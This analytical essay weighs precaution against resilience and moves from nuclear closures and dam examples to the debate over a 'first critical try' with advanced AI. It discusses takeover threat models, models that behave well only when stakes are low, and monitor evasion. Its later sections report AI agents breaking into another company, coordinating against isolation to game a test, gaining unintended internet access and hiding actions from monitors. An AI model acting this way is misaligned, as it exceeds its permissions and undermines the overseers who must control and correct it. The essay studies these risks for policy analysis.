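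Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing. Suppose a government bans nuclear power because a reactor might melt down. Power companies would then burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the principle forbids the ban too. If the government also bans coal, some people will go without heating in winter, so the principle forbids that ban as well.

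He thinks the principle seems to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they give more weight to the patients a new drug might harm than to those it might save. They assume nature is benign. They also fear dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, more than dangers that get little attention, such as heat waves.

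This objection is decisive against a rule of always being cautious, but weaker against Bostrom's argument, which concerns one class of harms for which Sunstein himself makes an exception. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes special precautions where the harm might be catastrophic. His *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) adds that officials who cannot put a probability on a disastrous outcome may need the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a new kind of plant might earn $10 billion or might cause $1 trillion of damage, and doing without it would cost $5 billion at most. Someone following maximin does without the plant and doesn't need to know how likely the damage is.

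The rule of eliminating the worst case has a weakness, since it lets a very unlikely disaster outweigh a nearly certain benefit. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* lists three situations in which following it causes serious problems: when doing so imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. For instance, a ban on some branch of biology might prevent an engineered plague or the discovery of a cure for a natural one.

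If both choices could end in catastrophe, maximin gives little help and Sunstein's original objection applies again. Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance has this problem, since it could lead to tyranny, but a ban on mirror bacteria doesn't, because people would lose little by never making them.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use the precautionary principle to argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even if no one has established how large that risk is. This may show that governments should do something, but not what they should do. For each measure, governments would still have to ask Sunstein's question about what the measure itself puts at risk.

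### Plans for disasters nobody can handle

People who prepare for a disaster may produce plans that exist only on paper. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents", and he explains where the idea came from in University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a rock and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Clarke went to the town of Valdez, where the oil pipeline ends, and learned at the public library that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

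The oil industry had plans, and claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. In one set of figures, for 4,000 barrels, the planners expected 400 barrels to evaporate or weather away, skimming boats to collect 1,000, and another 1,000 to disperse. Workers would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. Boats and shore workers together would collect more than 60 per cent of the oil. Clarke would call 20 per cent a success, and he says nobody has ever achieved that on open water. The planners had assumed that methods that work on small spills in sheltered water would also work on large ones.

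He predicted the same failure when BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. BP's plan for spills in the Gulf listed walruses among the animals to protect, although no walruses live there. Government scientists later estimated that crews had skimmed about 3 per cent of the oil from the water and burned about 5 per cent. Engineers did better at the well, capturing about a sixth of the oil before it could spread.

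Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), describes plans to evacuate Long Island after a reactor accident and to deliver the post after a nuclear war. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) recounts how members of Congress asked which survivors would be writing letters and who would be left to read them. In Guillén's summary, these plans turn a danger that nobody understands into an "acceptable risk", and may even increase the danger if people relax because they think someone has a plan. However, he finds Clarke unclear about whether the plans do harm or have no effect.

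Most of the plans Clarke describes are for recovering from a disaster rather than preventing one. His work seems to support Wildavsky because it shows experts claiming knowledge they don't have, but it also shows people overestimating how well they can clean up, evacuate and rebuild. That counts at least as much against relying on resilience. Clarke blames officials and companies for failing to think about the worst case, and Guillén notes that Clarke describes several disasters that realistic planning made less harmful. A company that admits it cannot clean up a large spill has a stronger reason to prevent one.

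Experience does not reliably solve the problem either. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often write "lessons learned" reports to show they have acted on a disaster, and that people generally ignore these reports afterwards. In 1979, another well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and spilled oil for nearly ten months after the failure of its blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency. The blowout preventer on BP's well also failed in 2010.

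### What closing reactors cost

The harm from precaution is hard to see, because nobody can identify a patient who would have been saved by a drug that no company developed. Nuclear power is an exception. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan and Germany shut down reactors that had been running for years, so economists could compare outcomes with and without them. Both governments were reacting to Fukushima, but the German closures were a precaution against an accident that Germany had never had.

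Japan went from getting about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power to getting none by 2014. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects in a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. They could compare regions because prices had risen more in those that had depended more on reactors. They first estimated how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and then how much the reduced use increased deaths in very cold weather.

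"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" estimates that higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear plants caused at least 1,280 extra deaths during cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which held 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country was affected at the same rate, the total would be about 4,600, though the cities may not have been typical. The paper compares the 1,280 deaths with 1,232 that officials had linked to the evacuation around Fukushima. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

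The price estimate may include deaths that prices did not cause, because the government was also urging people to save electricity, most strongly where power was short. *Energy Saving May Kill* (Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. Those deaths would still be a result of the closures. Officials later raised their count of deaths linked to the evacuation and its aftermath to more than 2,300, so the claim that the closures killed more people than the accident now depends on extending the estimate beyond the 21 cities.

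That comparison with the deaths in 2011 is also the wrong test of the policy, because closing reactors in 2012 could only prevent future accidents. The study does not estimate how many there would have been. Some closures were probably sensible while inspectors checked whether other plants could withstand a tsunami. The figures are stronger evidence against keeping nearly all the reactors shut for years.

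Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha examined the early years in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power plants to train a statistical model of how each plant responds to demand, fuel prices and the weather, then predicted how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. The difference between that prediction and what happened was mostly extra coal power and imported electricity. Finally, they estimated how far the pollution would spread and how many people it would kill.

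The 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from pollution and a total cost of about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from those deaths. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, and deaths from pollution were still the largest part.

These deaths are estimated by applying medical studies of air pollution to small changes in the air that millions of people breathe, and their cost depends on the value put on each life. It is also hard to know what Germany would have done otherwise. Under a 2002 law, the reactors were already due to close gradually, and the government had extended their lives only in 2010. Supporters of the closures argue that they strengthened the case for wind and solar power, which would reduce coal burning later. The study does not settle this, because it compares how plants ran in the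 years after the first closures.

Even so, one can estimate how dangerous the reactors would have had to be to justify the cost of closing them. Suppose an accident would cost €200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. For the closures to save €3 billion to €8 billion a year in expected accident costs, the yearly chance of an accident would have to be between 1.5 and 4 per cent. For eight reactors, that is one accident in every 200 to 530 years of reactor operation. The American record since Three Mile Island rules out a meltdown rate above about one in 1,500 such years, and most meltdowns would cost much less than Fukushima.

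The result changes if the worst accident could be much larger. If it cost €1 trillion, the closures would be worth their cost at an accident rate between one in 1,000 and one in 2,700, and the American record cannot rule out all of that range. This possibility deserves some weight because nuclear losses have a heavy tail. But accidents of that size would have to happen at those rates, and little in the record suggests that they do.

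A reactor accident can ruin a region, but it leaves plenty of people to learn from it, so the objection that recovery requires a survivor doesn't apply to nuclear power. The right test is whether prevention avoids more harm than it causes. By most reasonable estimates, Germany's reactor closures fail that test. Wildavsky's warning about the hidden harm of precaution was sound for the technology he was writing about.

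### When waiting teaches anything

A government that is unsure about a technology can also wait until it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), separately showed that people who compare only average costs and benefits will act too soon if the action cannot be undone and better information is on its way. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

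Suppose a town could dam its river. The dam would earn £2 million in the first decade, while few people are connected to it, and £10 million in the second. There is an even chance that it would wipe out a fish stock that will be worth £20 million in the second decade. On average, building now is worth 2 + 10 − (½ × 20), or £2 million. Never building is worth nothing, so the dam is the better choice in an ordinary comparison.

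But suppose biologists can find out during the first decade whether the fish would survive. The town can then wait and build only if the dam proves safe. This gives it an even chance of earning £10 million, worth £5 million on average, and it never loses the fish. Waiting is worth £3 million more than building immediately, even though the dam looked worthwhile.

Waiting is not always better. If the dam would earn more than £5 million in its first decade, the town should build at once and accept the risk. Without the biologists, waiting has no value, because the town would learn nothing in those ten years and would still face the same even chance.

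Sunstein compares this kind of waiting to buying an option, in which people give up something now to keep the ability to prevent a harm later. He also applies the idea to climate change, since some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries. Preventive measures can be irreversible too. A country that dismantles its reactors cannot easily replace them if it later decides they were safe.

The town's best choice depends on whether the fish could return if the town removed the dam, and whether anyone can learn the answer without building the dam. If the fish could return, the town can build now, watch what happens, and remove the dam after ten years if necessary. The table gives the average value of each choice.

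| | Fish would return if the town removed the dam | Fish would never return |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists can find out beforehand | Build now: £7 million. Wait: £5 million | Build now: £2 million. Wait: £5 million |
| Only a dam will show the effect | Build now: £7 million. Wait: nothing | Build now: £2 million. Wait: nothing |

Of the four cases, waiting is better only when the damage is permanent and people can learn about it without causing it, so an advocate of delay has to show that both conditions hold.

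Two recent economic models of AI lead to opposite conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to do serious damage, in which case some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The longer no damage appears, the more confident people become that the technology is safe. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology expected to bring faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because there will be more to lose later and waiting means giving up only the smaller early gains.

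In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans assumes that regulators discover harms by watching people use AI. Delaying adoption then delays both the harms and their discovery, and faster adoption is usually better because it reveals problems sooner. His case for speed is stronger if people can stop using the technology when they find a problem.

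They differ in whether they assume people learn about harms as time passes or only by using the technology. Neither assumption holds for all technologies. Biologists showed that recombinant bacteria were harmless to mice without releasing any, and chemists worked out in a laboratory what CFCs do to ozone. But nobody knew how the 737 MAX's faulty software would behave in service until pilots encountered it in flight. Doctors discovered the harm from the hormone DES only after people had used it and time had passed.

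Pausing a technology is worthwhile only if people learn about it during the pause, either through research that can answer the question behind the pause or from other people's use of it. The United States learned about thalidomide from its use in Europe and elsewhere, where families suffered the harm. Learning from others' use works only when the harm stays where the technology is used.

The hardest case is in the bottom right of the table, where the harm is permanent and people can discover it only by causing it. A small trial often helps. Suppose the town first dams a tributary with a tenth of the river's water and fish. It risks only £2 million worth of fish to learn whether to build the rest, and the plan is worth £4.7 million on average, nearly as much as waiting for the biologists. But if even the small dam could wipe out every fish in the river, the plan is worth only £0.2 million,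 because the town would be taking the whole risk for a tenth of the early income.

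## Whether advanced AI allows more than one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks developers of advanced AI are in the same position as the town whose smallest dam could wipe out every fish. They can study an AI system too weak to overpower humanity and fix whatever goes wrong with it. But if the first system strong enough to overpower humanity fails badly, nobody will be left to fix it. He is mainly concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. He wants the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, solved beforehand.

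### Yudkowsky's claim

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that could cause irrecoverable harm if it were unsafe. He accepted that they could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. He also thought people with unlimited retries would eventually learn which ideas worked, as they have in other sciences.

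Yudkowsky (2026) used three historical examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* to try to correct the many readers who thought he meant that lessons from weaker systems are useless.

Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976 and worked there for six years. No engineer could reach it, but NASA had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including any that might have fixed the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

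AI developers also rely on being able to correct a system after building it, by retraining it or shutting it down. A fault that led the system to evade retraining or prevent a shutdown would disable the means of fixing that fault, as overwriting the antenna software did. Yudkowsky compares such means of correction to an aircraft's wings, which hold it up without abolishing gravity.

But Viking 1 is a more encouraging example than he suggests. NASA had planned for it to work on the surface for only 90 days, and engineers have used radio commands to keep other distant spacecraft working. After a memory chip failed on Voyager 1, more than 15 billion miles away, they restored the spacecraft in 2024 by storing the affected software elsewhere in its memory. Remote repair often works for a long time, but that is not enough if a single bad repair can kill everyone.

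NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. The probe failed even though they knew the relevant physics almost exactly, had flown earlier probes and had spent years planning.

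Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its borders after the First World War. French generals had learned from that war and thought the Ardennes forest would hold up an invader long enough for them to move troops there. In May 1940 the German army got through too quickly, and France fell within weeks, so the generals had no chance to build a better line once they saw their mistake.

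But Germany also had only one try at that invasion, and it succeeded. Having one try does not make failure likely. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since nobody learns from being fatally poisoned, yet people drink without worrying because poison is so unlikely. Yudkowsky therefore also needs to show that alignment is hard. He thinks it is, mainly because developers understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood the Mars Observer. He compares developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not explain why.

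### What people expect to learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, replied to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that there will be a first critical try, but he expects researchers to learn a great deal before it from experiments, small failures and trial and error. For example, they can deliberately produce a small alignment failure in the laboratory and see which remedies work.

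He thinks the first critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists. When a bridge falls down, its builders have to find out why. Developers whose model shows a small fault can carry on without understanding it, and they have no certain way to tell which small faults resemble the fatal one.

In a comment on that essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks added that models may begin to deceive people before they are good at it. Young children lie long before they can do it convincingly. If models do the same, researchers will catch early attempts and can practise on them.

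Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, expected safeguards to improve along with the models. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that developers only need to know how to align a model good enough to help with alignment research, not a superintelligence. That model can then help them align the next one. His argument relies on checking work usually being easier than doing it.

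Checking is least reliable when the work has been designed to pass the check. A programmer can hide a flaw in software so well that reviewers take years to find it. If a model is trying to mislead the people and models that check its work, checking that work may be harder than producing it. Leike's plan also still ends with a first critical try, though developers would have better tools by then.

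### Whether a critical try has to come

Carlsmith asks whether people could avoid a first critical try while still building very capable AI. He defines a first critical try as the first time that AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Until then, people are safe even if the systems have bad aims, but afterwards they are safe only if the systems choose not to use the advantage. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

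| Kind of advantage | How AI could overpower people | Prospects of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system acts alone | Best of the four, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single system |
| Coordination | Several systems act together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power within a short time, without coordinating | Hardest, since cutting off communication between them does not prevent it |
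| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a longer time, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each case |

The remedy for the first kind creates the difficulty with the second. To stop a superintelligent hacker, a country might need a superintelligent defender, and to supervise an AI assistant whose work nobody understands, it might need another AI. Although no single system could then take over, all of them together might be able to. Carlsmith thinks people could delay the point at which this becomes possible by limiting how AI systems communicate, or by using defences that are not AI agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions). He doubts that limits on communication would hold against highly superintelligent agents.

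Systems could also act at about the same time without any plan. A war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one might act first and others join in. People may have time to regain control between two escapes that are six months apart, but may not if both happen in the same week.

Yudkowsky answers that a scheme for keeping AI systems in balance is part of the one try, because everyone dies if it fails. That is true of a scheme that protects people from systems already able to overpower them. But if Carlsmith's first remedy works, no single system ever gains that ability, and people can survive the failure of any one system and learn from it. In terms of the ruin threshold, Carlsmith wants to lower the share of failures that end the series.

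In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will suddenly become powerful. They expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses have to reorganise their work before they gain much from a new technology. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and argue that a company won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

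Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience. They would rather strengthen defences against hacking than try to keep powerful models from attackers, who they expect will obtain them anyway. They also fear that restricting AI to a few companies would make everyone depend on those companies not to fail.

Their argument is strong for harms that grow with adoption, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. It is weaker for failures inside the companies that develop AI, because these can happen before any customer has used the system, when slow adoption gives no protection. An agent able to break into computers can also gain access that nobody chose to give it.

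### How far lessons carry over

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that there will be a first critical try and that people can learn something before it. They disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. Suppose a future system could have ten fatal faults, and each has some chance of showing up first in weaker systems, where developers find it and fix it for good. The table gives the chance that developers find all ten. The last column is for the case where other safeguards contain nine out of ten of the faults developers miss.

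| Chance that each fault shows up early | Chance that all ten do | Chance of avoiding disaster with other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

Developers in the middle row would find nine out of ten faults on average, which Christiano could fairly call learning a lot. They would still probably miss a fatal one, as Yudkowsky fears. Other safeguards make a large difference, which is the best argument for resilience even if Yudkowsky is right about alignment. But all these numbers are invented, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

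The table also assumes that the faults are independent. A system that learned to hide its faults from its developers would probably hide several at once, so deception matters more than any other single fault in this debate.

Yudkowsky points out that lending a trustee ten dollars can't show whether they would steal a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. Suppose researchers think an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an unsafe one has a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving in each test. After 50 clean tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.5 per cent, since 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005. But if an unsafe system can tell that the stakes are low in these tests and always behaves well for that reason, it will pass all 50 just as a safe one would, so the chance that it is unsafe remains 50 per cent.

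Researchers can respond by making a test look like a real opportunity, or by studying a model's internal calculations as well as its behaviour. Carlsmith hopes they might catch systems attempting a takeover and learn from that. The first method works only while researchers can fool the system, and the second only while they can interpret what they find. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that "it's harder to conduct oversight" of models as they become more powerful.

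Researchers could partly test this by taking a safeguard developed for one generation of models and seeing how well it works, unchanged, on the next. Regular failures would support Yudkowsky's pessimism, while safeguards that mostly held would support Christiano's optimism. Even a good record would leave doubt about the first system strong enough to take over, because no earlier system would have had that opportunity.

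### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

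OpenAI published its report on 26 August, along with reports by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were trying to take over the world, and they were far from able to. Still, hundreds of them worked together in a way their developer had tried to prevent. Carlsmith had named limits on coordination as a possible line of defence, and this limit failed while the agents were still weak enough for people to stop them. Christiano expects people to learn from early, survivable failures of this kind.

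OpenAI did change its behaviour. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, two days after the reports came out.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that the company had not intended. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown faults, including some in software that other companies use, and OpenAI repaired its systems before it resumed training on 1 October. This was a small success for Leike's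 idea, since one generation of AI helped build safeguards for the next.

On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood, said that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but that the groups had not checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

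Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. The developers found a fault in testing and acted on it before release, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

The problem affected more than one company. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that officials processed none of them and found no damage to the department's systems. The harm was trivial, but the department did not learn of the first application until about five months after the model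 submitted it.

### How the government responded

American officials and companies made several new commitments within three months of the attack. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, says this reflects the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the agreement, promising internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the promises in court.

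On 4 October President Trump set up a task force on AI and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Five days later, after Anthropic's disclosure, the task force said that companies must report and repair security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but announced no penalties. The following week its head, Jay Clayton, said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements at that point, so it is unclear how firm the earlier demand was.

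The agreement got its first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those controls include checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to what happened in July.

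| Response | Days after the attack ended | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a training pause | 36 | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | 44 | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Companies sign the White House agreement | 78 | Nobody |
| Task force demands incident reports | 88 | The government, but with no stated penalty |
| Deadline to hire external auditors | 171 | Nobody |
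| Federal law setting safety standards | None after 144 days | — |

The first steps came faster than they did for fire, cars and aviation. American aviation opened its confidential reporting system more than a year after the TWA crash, while OpenAI published an investigation with outside help within six weeks. Officials also quickly reversed a bad decision. The administration had asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to new models for safety testing, but dropped the request by mid-October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

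The response was much less binding. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In practice the government has some control over new models through a review that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system. But the administration had not published the framework behind the review, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An unpublished rule may restrain companies, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently or improve it after a failure.

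Most of the laws that bind AI companies were passed before the attack. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Legislators passed all three in anticipation of harms that had hardly begun. The failures of 2026 have so far led mainly to promises rather than enforceable rules.

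But those laws may not cover failures like the July attack well. California's law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but an escape that harms no one might fall outside both definitions. In late July, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring software. That delay concerned different duties and was planned before the attack, but it shows that even enacted rules can be delayed.

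It is too early to know whether the corrections will last, and the early signs are mixed. An OpenAI model gained internet access less than four weeks after the company published its report on the July attack. The September incident was smaller, and OpenAI stopped training at once, so the company had learned to react to this general kind of failure but not yet to prevent it. OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to end its pauses, while competing with companies that had not paused.

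The public body best placed to preserve the lessons is weak. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing its AI safety reports by August, and officials recently asked it to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring it more money and influence, but critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings. Congress made the board that investigates air crashes independent of the transport department for a similar reason. The article also contrasts AI testing with car testing, in which government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set standards.

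Congress may yet pass stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. According to the Associated Press, two years before the bill appeared, people knew AI best for simple tasks such as research and making images. AI could go through most of another change that large before the delayed measures take effect.

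The bills also face a divided government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that members of both parties formed a group on AI safety. Trump, who opposes anything that might slow the industry, can still veto what Congress passes. Such delays can be long. Seat belts existed for twenty-five years before the first American state required people to use them.

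The incidents of 2026 therefore meet some of the conditions for learning from small failures better than others. The warnings came early, and people heard about them. Developers were willing to fix the particular faults, but nobody has yet had the power to make them wait until the general problem is solved. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the July attack had the same mechanism that a future takeover would have, and one year of incidents is not enough to settle the question.

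### How much evidence to wait for

Many people accept that governments should regulate AI eventually but disagree about how much evidence of danger should come first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for some thirty governments, says that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence and AI improves suddenly, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

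California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced this choice in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. He said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. A year later he signed a narrower law, which mostly makes companies disclose what they are doing.

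Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favours inaction on dangers that are hard to study. They compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's in the 1960s and the oil industry's in the 1980s, when companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They still want governments to use evidence, and propose that the first rules should produce it. They list 15 goals for such rules, including incident reporting and protection for employees who reveal dangers.

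The comparison with tobacco does not show that AI is dangerous, because companies with safe products also ask for evidence before they accept restrictions. Some AI companies also asked for rules in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI called for independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that models would have to pass before release. But the proposal to gather evidence first is sound whichever side is right about the danger. Incident reports would support Yudkowsky's critics if they showed that failures were minor and easy to fix.

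How much evidence is enough depends on what a measure costs. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule is worth having if the disaster has more than a 1 per cent chance of happening without it. A government that waits until the disaster is more likely than not is requiring a probability fifty times higher. But if officials believed every prediction of a trillion-dollar disaster, they could justify a great many rules this way, which is Wildavsky's complaint about endless lists of imaginary dangers. Cheap measures that produce information mostly avoid this problem, because they make later predictions easier to judge.

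Stronger measures need a threshold, and the 2026 proposals set different ones. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale.

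The bill would let the government act on a foreseeable risk, before such damage occurs. But officials would have to persuade a judge that the risk was near, using evidence from systems that had not yet caused a disaster. If Yudkowsky is right that a dangerous system may behave well until it can win, officials could lack that evidence when they most need it.

A coalition of campaign groups thinks the existing evidence is sufficient. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), the coalition wrote that the summer's incidents had made clear that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". It asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The incidents support the request for audits better than they support the claim of existential risk. They showed that developers could lose control of their agents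 and take days to notice, which is a good reason for outside inspection. But they leave open whether a stronger system would try to overpower humanity and how likely it would be to succeed.
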